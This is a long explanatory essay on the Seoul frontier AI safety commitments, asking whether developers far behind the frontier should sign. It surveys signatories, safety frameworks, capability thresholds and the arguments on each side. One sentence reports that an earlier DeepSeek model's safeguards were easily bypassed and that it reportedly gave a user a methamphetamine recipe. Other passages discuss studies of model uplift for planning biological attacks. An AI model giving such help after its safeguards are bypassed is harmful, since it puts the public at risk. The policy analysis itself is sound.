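# Should voluntary frontier AI safety commitments include developers far behind the frontier?

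## The Seoul commitments and who signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges by AI companies to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, and four more joined in February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a policy explaining how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The pledges are not legally binding, and a company that breaks one risks little beyond criticism.

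The frontier is the capability level of the most advanced general-purpose AI models at a given date. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set it. Most of the other signatories were trailing developers, meaning firms that trained their own general models but were well behind the frontier. They include Naver, a South Korean internet company; G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi; Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells models to businesses; and Magic, a Californian start-up working on automated coding. The hosts presented this breadth as an achievement, and the UK government's announcement stressed that the companies came from around the world and that the list of signatories had grown since the Bletchley Park summit the year before.

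### Frameworks and thresholds

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, which is a company's public account of how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, after developing it with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits the analyst Holden Karnofsky with formalising the general structure as an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model has capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place.

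A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a framework might set a threshold at the point where a model can give someone with an ordinary science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. Before releasing such a model to anyone, the company might need filters that reliably block that help and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. This threshold is absolute because it describes a fixed level of ability. A company can also set a relative threshold, which depends on how its model compares with those of other developers.

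It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Zhang and colleagues recount that when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant one, so the company switched on the stronger protections as a precaution. A framework therefore commits a company to a programme of testing as well as to safeguards.

Karnofsky's argument for if-then rules was that people can agree on them without agreeing on whether the danger is close. The same feature makes it possible to ask trailing developers to sign. A company whose models are nowhere near X gives up very little today by promising Y. (Critics can turn this around and ask what such a promise is worth.)

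Nine of the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025 contain capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers that come up most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

### What the signatories promised

The commitments are about two pages long and list eight numbered duties under three "outcomes". AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a full copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

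Outcome 1 concerns risk management, and most of the substance is here. Signatories agree to do the following:

- assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them;
- explain which safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds, including security for the weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) of unreleased models;
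- lay down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below that point;
- keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Under Outcome 2, accountability, a signatory must assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company to honour the duties above. Under Outcome 3, transparency, companies report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, and explain what role, if any, outsiders play in checking their work.

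Signatories made two further promises outside the numbered list. They affirmed a set of current best practices, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and video. They also agreed to produce the safety framework by the next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025.

The companies kept considerable discretion. They can base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Tech Monitor reported that the parties did not agree on a common, precise definition, so each company sets its own thresholds with input from governments and other trusted outsiders. A company may also change its approach later if it explains why publicly. Two signatories can therefore comply fully while being bound to very different requirements.

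### Whom the duties cover

The text ends with a problematic definition of "frontier AI" as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the ...". All mentions of models in the document "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only".

A strict reading of this releases most of the signatories from most of the duties. Naver had no model in 2024 that matched OpenAI's best, so it had no frontier model to assess, monitor against a threshold or hold back from release. Its promise not to deploy an intolerably dangerous model applied only to a model it might train later. The strict reading is awkward even for companies near the top, since only a handful of models at any moment, perhaps one or two, match the most advanced in every respect.

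The problem gets worse with time, because the standard rises as the leading models improve. A trailing developer might need two years to build a model as capable as the one for which the leaders first introduced protections against biological misuse. Its model would then pose the danger that prompted those protections, but the leaders would have built more capable models, so it still would not match "the most advanced models". On the strict reading, the duties might never apply to this developer, however capable its models became in absolute terms. Taking the phrase to mean the most advanced models of May 2024 would avoid the problem, but the text contains no date.

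On a looser reading, a signatory is a developer of advanced general-purpose models, and the duties apply to the best models it has. This is probably closer to what the hosts had in mind when they recruited these companies. The duty to publish a framework fits this reading best, because it falls on the organisation, it has a calendar deadline, and outside monitors have applied it to every signatory without first asking whether the company had a frontier model. A strict reader could still object that it is odd to require a policy for managing frontier models from a firm that has no such models.

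A company's use of the word "frontier" does not establish that its models meet the Seoul definition. When Mistral, a French developer and an original signatory, previewed Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, it presented the results under the heading "Frontier performance" and described the model as competitive with the strongest open-source models in the world. The Seoul definition uses a broader comparison, with the most advanced models of any kind.

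### The twenty signatories

The original sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute (a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi), xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's official notice, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has listed more companies since 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that the additions were Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

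The governments published no ranking with the list, so any grouping by distance from the frontier is a judgement. A reasonable grouping for 2024 puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier. It counts Meta, xAI and Mistral, whose best models were only some months behind, as fast followers, and the remaining fourteen as trailing developers. Zhipu and 01.AI are the hardest to place and might reasonably belong higher, since both had models that did well on public leaderboards that year.

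These fourteen have little in common beyond their distance from the frontier. Amazon and Microsoft, which are among the richest companies in the world, sold access to frontier models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, but their own models were weaker. IBM trained modest models for business use, and Samsung trained them largely for its own devices and staff. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips used to train and run AI, and MLex described it as principally a hardware developer. Magic was a small start-up that said it aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) by automating research and coding. MiniMax made character-based chatbots as well as language models. Inflection AI had lost two of its three founders and most of its staff to Microsoft shortly before it signed.

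A developer's size is therefore separate from its distance behind the frontier, though discussions of "smaller developers" tend to conflate the two. Distance affects how soon a company's models could become dangerous, and so whether the duties matter yet. Size affects whether the company can afford to carry them out, and how fast it could catch up if it chose to. A giant like Samsung can pay for a safety team even though it has no dangerous models to test, while a start-up like Magic could in principle need such a team before it can pay for one.

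A developer's distance from the frontier can also change. Zhipu now operates as Z.ai, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the safety practices of leading AI companies, includes it among nine firms chosen partly for their rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek, also among the nine, never signed the Seoul commitments, though both signed a domestic Chinese pledge in December 2024 along with fifteen other companies. The Seoul list therefore includes some developers that were far from the frontier and omits some that were closer.

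### Who has published a framework

By the Paris summit, official interest had shifted. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, noted that discussion there was more about AI's benefits than its risks. The deadline still had some effect. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed twelve published frameworks in March 2025, one of them (xAI's) still a draft. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. All twelve were already on METR's list in March, and the list was the same in December, so the growth must have been concentrated around the deadline.

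Six signatories had published no framework for severe risks. IBM had published only a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung only a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

| Distance from the frontier in 2024 | Published a framework | Published another kind of document | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | | |
| Fast followers | Meta, xAI | | Mistral |
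| Trailing developers | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | IBM, Samsung | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

*Publication as of December 2025, from METR's list; the grouping by distance is approximate.*

Half of the trailing developers have published a framework. Size does not explain the split very well. Among the large companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia published one while IBM and Samsung did not, and among the start-ups, Cohere and Magic did while Inflection AI and MiniMax did not. Nationality explains it a little better, at least for the three Chinese signatories, none of which has published a framework, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

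Little evidence suggests that the tally has changed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, recorded that Mistral and Z.ai had signed the commitments but not published a framework. It did not grade 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, so METR's December 2025 count remains the most recent for those four. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which already had frameworks, continued to revise them.

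Published counts of the companies that have not kept the commitments differ, mostly because they treat IBM and Samsung differently. METR puts those two in a separate category and counts six companies with no framework document. Zhang and colleagues use METR's data but count every company without a proper framework, which gives eight of twenty. The commitments call for a framework "focused on severe risks", and neither IBM's nor Samsung's document has that focus, so eight is the better count.

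Another figure of six in circulation refers to a different set of companies. Just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories but not the four companies that joined in February 2025. It gave six of them an F and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had left at least one component of the pledge unfulfilled. The best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, repeated the result in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as six compliant, four partly compliant and six falling short. The six that received an F are probably IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, the six original signatories for which METR lists no proper framework.

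Some people would include trailing developers in voluntary commitments like these because those developers may have dangerous models in a year or two and should have their rules ready before then. Others would limit the commitments to the few companies at or near the frontier, arguing that distant members add paperwork without adding safety and may make the commitments less meaningful for everyone else. A third group of proposals would admit trailing developers on lighter terms, with duties that grow as their models become more capable.

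## The case for including trailing developers

The British and Korean hosts defended the Seoul list mainly by pointing to its geographical breadth, and said little about why it should include companies behind the frontier. The fuller case consists of five arguments, drawn from the signatories' statements and from researchers who were mostly writing about safety frameworks in general. Some steps in these arguments are reconstructions because nobody has spelled them out in public.

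### Readiness

A safety framework requires people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, tests for them to run, and someone with the authority to stop a release. The readiness argument is that a trailing developer should start on these before it needs them:

- Building this capacity takes time.
- A trailing developer will probably train a dangerous model eventually, and may get little warning.
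- Rules are cheap to accept while they affect no product, and expensive once a company has a finished model and customers waiting for it.
- A trailing developer should therefore commit now.

Karnofsky made most of this argument about all developers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company with if-then rules can estimate when its models will reach a threshold, then work out whom it must hire and what it must build by then. He cites Anthropic, which said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. He suggests that the commitment may involve little more than running tests if the danger is remote.

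METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies in this position, shows how small the first steps could be. The developer runs inexpensive benchmark tests on its best models and forecasts how much more computing power it could put into training before a model crossed a threshold. A named team reports the forecasts to the chief executive, and the company shares them with an outside auditor every few months. (METR's *Published company policies* describes the template as illustrative and not a recommendation.)

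Two trailing signatories gave reasons of this kind. G42 (2025) said that its framework would help it deal with risks "before they become critical". Naver wrote in its 2024 framework that some people expect loss of control to become possible as AI systems advance, and that it should keep monitoring this risk against set criteria. It planned to reassess its most capable systems every three months, and again if their capabilities rose more than sixfold. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) instead concentrates on the services the company builds with AI models.

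The main difficulty is that the cheapest promises do the least to prepare a company. Staff and tests cost money, and a company can make a promise cheaply by putting them off. Magic's policy, which METR quotes, commits the company to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before it deploys frontier coding models, so Magic could publish the policy before it had the tests. A defender can reply that benchmark tests and a named team cost something, though not much, and are a reasonable start. This reply holds only if companies that write a policy early later hire the staff and build the tests, and the whole argument depends on that factual premise.

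A trailing developer might also do better to wait. Karnofsky concedes that many current tests could look ill-conceived after another year or two of experience. A company behind the leaders can learn from their mistakes and copy what worked. How long it can safely wait depends on its lag, the time between the frontier reaching a capability level and its own models reaching it.

### Norm diffusion

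Companies are still working out what a good safety framework contains, and they can learn from one another's. A published commitment also makes some excuses harder to sustain. For example, if one developer hires outside auditors, its competitors can't easily claim that outside audits are impractical. Both benefits should grow as more companies publish frameworks, which is a reason to include trailing developers.

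The point about excuses comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). For this study, SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54%, so the typical company could triple its score by promising only what competitors had already promised.

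Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) add a motive for copying in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Many AI companies want the public to see them as responsible, so published grades could start a "race to the top". In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release that announced the commitments, their colleague Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly predicted that the commitments would speed up the creation of shared standards.

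None of these people singled out trailing developers, but the argument extends to them fairly naturally. If Cohere can afford a safety measure, Google can too, whereas a start-up can infer very little about what it can afford from Google's example. Leaders may also learn from trailing developers. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework describes in any detail a senior executive dedicated to risk. The only other frameworks that mention a similar role are those of G42, Cohere and Microsoft, all trailing developers.

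However, a promise is weak evidence of feasibility if the company has never had to keep it. G42 can show that a trailing developer is able to appoint a risk officer or publish test results, but until it has a model that is both valuable and dangerous, it can't show that a company is able to hold one back. Trailing developers can therefore set an example on the administrative parts of a framework, but not yet on the parts that would require the leaders to sacrifice the most.

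Bad practice can spread as well. When a thin framework attracts no criticism, other companies learn how little they can commit to. The argument holds only if companies borrow mostly the stronger provisions from each other's frameworks and trailing developers have written some worth borrowing.

### Coverage

The coverage argument is about models that are behind the frontier but still dangerous:

- The harm a model can do depends on its absolute abilities, and its rank among other models is irrelevant.
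- Any given ability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, so more developers acquire it.
- Someone who wants help with an attack will look for a capable model with weak protections.
- Commitments limited to the leaders therefore leave a gap that grows as other developers catch up, and they should extend to any developer likely to reach a dangerous level.

Karnofsky made the claim about falling costs in the Carnegie Endowment essay, but he used it to argue instead that voluntary commitments won't be enough in the long run, because too many developers will be able to build dangerous models. METR's template uses an absolute threshold. Its example for general ability is the frontier of early 2024, and a developer whose model passes that point takes on more extensive duties.

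The step about attackers is a reconstruction, but Singer (2025) gives a small-scale example in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that people could easily get round the restrictions on an earlier, weaker DeepSeek model, which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

The case for including trailing developers is clearest for those that publish their models' weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. At least one trailing signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, intended to keep publishing them. Najwa Aaraj of the institute said in the UK government's press release that it was committed to making its large language models open source.

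The point about attackers also counts against partial coverage. If attackers look for the least protected model, signing up Naver and Samsung achieves little while another developer offers a comparable model without safeguards. The developers that most need rules are probably also the least likely to volunteer for them.

A related objection concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose a trailing developer releases, without safeguards, a model that could help people make a biological weapon. The release adds a great deal of risk if the only other models at that level are well guarded, but almost none if people can already download an equally capable unguarded model. The argument for including trailing developers therefore depends on whether they reach dangerous capability levels before comparable unguarded models are widely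 available.

### Reach

Frontier AI development was mostly American in 2024, so the hosts could not have assembled an international list of signatories without trailing developers. Every signatory from outside the United States except Mistral was a trailing developer. According to the argument from reach, voluntary commitments should recruit companies from many countries, even those that are behind, because severe AI risks cross borders and no government can impose rules on every developer abroad. A company's signature would also make its home government and local competitors more likely to accept the same standards.

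The summit's hosts made roughly this argument themselves. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in the UK government press release that agreement among companies from so many parts of the world set a precedent for global standards. His technology department repeated the point in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, said that no single country or company could ensure AI safety alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* contrasted the signatories with the "Western-centric" group of companies that had made promises at Bletchley Park six months earlier.

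A company's signature might add something when its government has not signed a related agreement, as in China's case. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement in Seoul, agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement. Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed the company commitments.

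Singer argues that voluntary safety commitments are of limited use without companies from China, one of the two most important countries for AI development, and reports that the organisers approached Chinese firms before the summit. He hoped that Chinese and US companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until their governments agreed on something permanent. To suggest that company pledges can influence the Chinese state, he points to recommendations that a government-guided industry alliance made in 2019 and 2020 alongside a voluntary pledge. These recommendations later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

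Some trailing signatories wanted an international process, probably in part because it would give them a say in standards that American firms would otherwise set. Lee Hae-jin, Naver's founder, told the summit that safe AI requires models from many regions, because a few dominant ones would shape how people everywhere understand their own history and culture (Asia Business Daily, *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*). Naver (2024) later wrote that building an international consensus on governing AI means listening to different voices. At the signing, Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, spoke of a collective responsibility to shape the technology's development.

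This argument, though, supports recruiting companies from outside the United States, whatever their distance from the frontier, so it is a weaker case for including trailing developers than it seems. Six of the fourteen trailing signatories are American (Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Microsoft and Nvidia) and add nothing to the list's geographic reach. Singer was writing about Chinese developers he considered at or near the frontier, so his reasoning supports including DeepSeek much more strongly than it supports including Naver.

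Wide membership can also conceal disagreement about what the commitments are for. When Cohere signed, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, which he called the most pressing concerns, and urged companies to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause problems. His view is defensible, but it differs from the focus on severe risks in the text he was endorsing.

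This argument assumes that a company's signature makes a difference in its own country. If G42 and the Emirati government would have behaved the same way without it, G42's membership adds little more than a name to the list.

### Fewer excuses

The last argument is about the effect on the leaders:

- Safeguards cost time and money, so a company that adopts them alone may lose ground to rivals.
- Leaders can cite rivals that have promised nothing as a reason to promise less themselves, or to abandon a promise.
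- Every rival that makes the same promise weakens this excuse.
- Commitments should therefore include as many developers as possible.

In the Carnegie Endowment essay, Karnofsky writes that rules only some developers follow could put the responsible ones at a disadvantage. He suggests that early commitments include an "escape clause" allowing a company to stop complying if a developer that isn't complying is close to building more capable models. Over time, he writes, building a wider consensus will be important. Leading developers worry about this disadvantage too. Anthropic cited collective action problems in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, as Zhang and colleagues recount.

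The hosts came close to this argument when they stressed that all the companies had accepted the same commitments. So did Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who said at the signing that the major AI companies now agreed on basic safety standards. Extending the argument to trailing developers is a reconstruction, and it is the argument's weakest step. A leader worries about rivals that might overtake it. Karnofsky's escape clause applies only when a developer outside the rules is close to building something better. A company two years behind doesn't meet that condition, so the leader couldn't use that company as an excuse even if it hadn't signed.

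The clause also refers to developers that are not "adhering" to the commitments, so signing helps only if the company keeps its word. A rival that signs and then ignores the pledge may even give a leader a new excuse. This is in some tension with the readiness argument, which favors signing early partly because it demands little of the company. A leader has little reason to be reassured by a promise that demands nothing of its rival.

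The best reply is that trailing developers sometimes catch up quickly. DeepSeek was little known before January 2025, when, according to Singer, it released one of the world's best open-source models. A pledge signed while a company is far behind could still matter if that company later becomes a serious competitor. The argument succeeds only if some trailing signatories close the gap and then keep their promises, or if the leaders already take these companies into account when deciding what to promise.

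## The case against including them

Most arguments against including trailing developers come from debates about other questions. Some critics thought voluntary pledges too weak, whoever signed them, and others wanted laws that would apply only to the largest developers. Their reasoning often applies here too, but exempting a company from a law is different from refusing its signature. A law can impose costs on an unwilling company, whereas Cohere and Naver chose to sign. To justify excluding such companies, a critic has to show that their signatures are useless or harmful.

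### Idle thresholds

The most demanding parts of a safety framework apply only when a model reaches a capability threshold. Some trailing developers may never train such a model. They might run out of money, concentrate on small models for one market, or start building on other companies' models. Their promises to add safeguards or halt a release would then never take effect, so there would be no point in asking them to sign.

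This section reconstructs the case from proposals for legislation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for government safety standards for a subset of AI projects that use very large resources. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the law should require only the largest developers to publish a framework, and suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks, it praised the exemptions for companies "less likely to develop powerful models". *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an American self-regulatory body like the one that polices stockbrokers. Membership would depend on having a model trained with at least 10²⁶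 computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market meet.

The wording of the Seoul commitments also lends some support to the case against inclusion. If "frontier AI" is read strictly, a trailing developer's duties might not apply even after its models became dangerous.

But these proposals all allow for the possibility that companies below the line will later cross it. Anthropic wants periodic reviews of the cut-offs, and Thomas wants to eventually replace the computing-power test with a capability test. Anderljung and colleagues expected that once people had identified dangerous systems, they could also spot training runs below the state of the art that were likely to produce the same abilities. Rules based on that knowledge would cover some trailing developers.

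One reply is that a rule does little harm while it doesn't apply. Samsung's promise not to release a dangerous model won't cost it any sales unless it trains one, and then the promise will be useful. Even if signing does no good, that doesn't show it does harm, so a critic who wants to turn companies away needs one of the other objections below. A framework can also include duties that apply from the first day. METR's template for trailing developers, for example, requires cheap tests of current models.

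The critic's case therefore depends heavily on the claim that trailing developers will never reach dangerous capability levels. If most of them will do so within a few years, their thresholds will take effect then.

### Dilution

Dilution is the weakening of a commitment's content or credibility when more parties join it. Both kinds of weakening appear in the full argument:

- Every signatory has to accept the same text.
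- The more the companies differ in money, products and opinions about risk, the fewer specific duties they will all accept.
- A text for twenty unlike companies will therefore be vague, and will ask less of the leaders than a text written for them alone.
- Outsiders treat a signature as a sign that a company takes severe risks seriously, and the sign becomes less reliable when companies with weak practices sign too.
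- Commitments should therefore include only companies that can accept strict terms.

This argument is a reconstruction, though some of its parts come from critics. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. With such wording, outsiders can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The Seoul text has similar gaps, including the exception for commercially sensitive information that Computer Weekly pointed out.

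Zach Stein-Perlman's *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024) gives some support to the point about credibility. Stein-Perlman, who created a website that rates AI companies on safety, complained that people paid almost no attention to the content of the leaders' safety policies and noted little more than that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had plans and other companies didn't. If outsiders notice only whether a plan exists, the leaders' plans will no longer set them apart once Cohere and Magic publish plans too.

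A defender of including them can answer that the leaders have their own reasons to prefer loose wording, so a text written for three companies might have been just as vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, argues that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them. The leaders had drafted those promises without having to satisfy Samsung or IBM. The shared text is also only a minimum, and a leader can promise more in its own framework.

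The four companies that joined in February 2025 can't have made the text vaguer, because the hosts had already published it. At most they made the label less informative, and only for people who neither read the frameworks nor look up a published grade.

The crux is a counterfactual: would the leaders have promised more, or kept their promises better, in a smaller group? (Scholars of international treaties argue about a similar trade-off between breadth and depth.)

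### Compliance theatre

A company engages in compliance theatre when it publishes documents that formally satisfy a pledge but doesn't change its behavior. The Seoul commitments make this fairly easy because companies set their own thresholds, so a short document with modest contents can be enough. The company can then tell customers and governments that it has met an international safety standard. If nobody scrutinizes the document, the company gains a reputation for safety that it hasn't earned, and the public is worse informed than if the company had never signed.

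Most of this argument comes from two critics of voluntary pledges. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project said that governments and civil society must make sure companies aren't "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they fail to keep. Stein-Perlman wrote that good safety policies probably need "the right spirit", and that most of the Seoul signatories didn't employ people to work on things like testing for dangerous capabilities. He added that people might not notice if one of them published a basically meaningless policy.

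Neither Stein-Perlman nor the Midas Project argued for a smaller list. Stein-Perlman thought it was good for international governance that Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and a Chinese company had joined. In its announcement, the Midas Project singled out three fast followers, Mistral, Meta and xAI, for falling short.

Applying the argument specifically to trailing developers requires a further step, which is a reconstruction. When a leader trains a dangerous model, outsiders can check whether the promised safeguards are in place. A trailing developer may not face that test for years, so it can keep getting credit for an empty promise for much longer.

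Cohere's announcement (2025) of its framework shows how closely a safety policy can resemble a sales pitch. It opens with business customers' need to protect their data and intellectual property, then describes how Cohere meets it, and mentions the Seoul summit as one of several industry commitments behind the document. This isn't evidence of bad faith, since a company can sincerely want both to be secure and to sell security. But a reader who knows only that Cohere fulfilled a pledge on severe risks would probably expect a different document.

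The best reply is that critics can judge a developer against what it has published. The Midas Project could give companies an F because they had promised something specific by a set date. A developer that never signs can't miss the deadline, though its practices may be just as poor. On this view, a thin framework is better than none as long as somebody reads it and points out what it lacks.

The matter would be easier to settle with evidence on whether companies behave differently after they sign, and whether customers and governments give credit for a signature without checking the company's safety practices. Researchers have studied the first question in voluntary programmes in other industries.

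### Misdirected effort

The next argument is about how a small company uses its safety staff:

- A company with few safety staff has to choose which risks they work on.
- Writing and maintaining a framework for severe risks takes some of their time.
- A trailing developer's models are too weak to help much with a catastrophe, but they can already cause ordinary harm.
- The framework therefore takes effort away from real harms and spends it on hypothetical ones.

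Cohere has come closest to making this argument itself. In its framework, Cohere (2025) concentrates on harms that might arise when businesses use its models. For example, a hiring manager might use a model to summarise CVs and get summaries that disadvantage some group of applicants. Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of this harm as high, and rates insecure code medium to high on both. It considers malware potentially very serious but unlikely, because businesses usually control how their staff use company software.

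The framework also explains why Cohere doesn't build its safety checks around thresholds for catastrophic abilities, as other companies do. Cohere accepts that possible future risks deserve consideration, but it describes studies of how likely these abilities are to arise and cause harm as "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and says they often lack a clear account of how the harm would come about. Its main example is research on biological weapons, which it says looks only at access to information, ignores the later steps of an attack, and doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". The announcement said more bluntly that the company was "not focused on speculative risks".

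For evidence, the framework links to a review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a group that included researchers from Cohere, several universities and other organisations. They examined four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack:

- In the earliest, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan one. The researchers concluded that the models could make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group that used only the internet.
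- RAND, an American research organisation, randomly gave some of its 45 participants a language model as well as the internet. Their plans didn't score significantly higher than those of participants with the internet alone.
- OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, and found no statistically significant benefit from GPT-4.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't fully report its methods or statistical significance.

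Peppin and colleagues added that a plan is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and by some estimates about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk, and called for better research on how future models might pose one.

The point about later steps is good, but the complaint about comparisons is weaker, because three of the four studies in this review did compare language models with the internet. The results also concern models from 2024 or earlier, and even for those models, a study with 45 participants could easily have missed a modest effect. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with such weapons. According to METR, OpenAI judged that one of its research tools, before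 safeguards were added, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

A bigger problem with using Cohere's reasoning to exclude trailing developers is that it applies to any developer's framework. If the evidence about biological weapons is too immature to justify a threshold, it is too immature for Anthropic and OpenAI as well. To justify excluding trailing developers in particular, Cohere would have to argue that its own models are too far behind the frontier to be dangerous, which doesn't depend on the quality of the research.

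The same disagreement about priorities was under way long before Seoul. In June 2023, Cohere's Aidan Gomez said that continuing to debate whether a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity was an "absurd use of our time". He was more worried about armies of fake social media accounts and people who trust chatbots for medical advice (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). Outside the industry, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questioned whether the threat was as pressing as nuclear war or climate change, and the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reported that many researchers and ethicists were frustrated with the doomsday talk. These critics were mainly objecting to talk of extinction, though, and a model doesn't have to be superintelligent to help someone make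 a biological weapon.

The reply to the argument about effort is that the two kinds of work may not compete very much. The same security team protects customer data and model weights, and people who test for insecure code can probably learn to test for help with cyberattacks. Amazon and Microsoft can afford to do both. Cohere's case also weakens the argument about effort, because the company signed the commitments and kept working on the risks it already cared about. But this doesn't much help the case for wide membership, since it is roughly what the dilution argument predicts.

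The strength of this objection depends on how many hours a framework takes from other safety work at a small company. A few weeks of one employee's time would be a minor burden even if the risk were remote, but a permanent testing programme could be a serious one.

### Thin oversight

A voluntary commitment is worth more if someone checks that the developer keeps it, but few people can do this. One argument against including developers far behind the frontier is that each additional signatory gives these people another framework to read and more models to test. Checking Naver leaves them less time to check OpenAI, whose models are more likely to be dangerous. On this argument, the commitments should cover only the few companies where checking does the most good.

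Governments accepted part of this reasoning before the Seoul summit. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), which had about two dozen researchers, said it couldn't evaluate every released model. It would focus on the most advanced models and choose them by estimated risk, based partly on training compute and accessibility. Its work at the frontier was also unfinished. Computer Weekly cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had promised the institute access to models before release had yet to provide it.

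Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make this case most fully, although they are writing about law rather than voluntary commitments. They want regulation to apply to large companies, with an illustrative trigger of $1 billion in annual spending on advanced AI research and development. They argue that broader rules could divert regulators from the most worrying risks when government already lacks technical expertise. They call avoiding the "dissemination and dilution" of these resources a chief priority.

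Extending the argument to voluntary pledges is a reconstruction, but including trailing developers does add to watchdogs' work. Stelling and colleagues made 780 separate judgments to score the twelve published frameworks, and 455 of those were for the seven frameworks from trailing developers.

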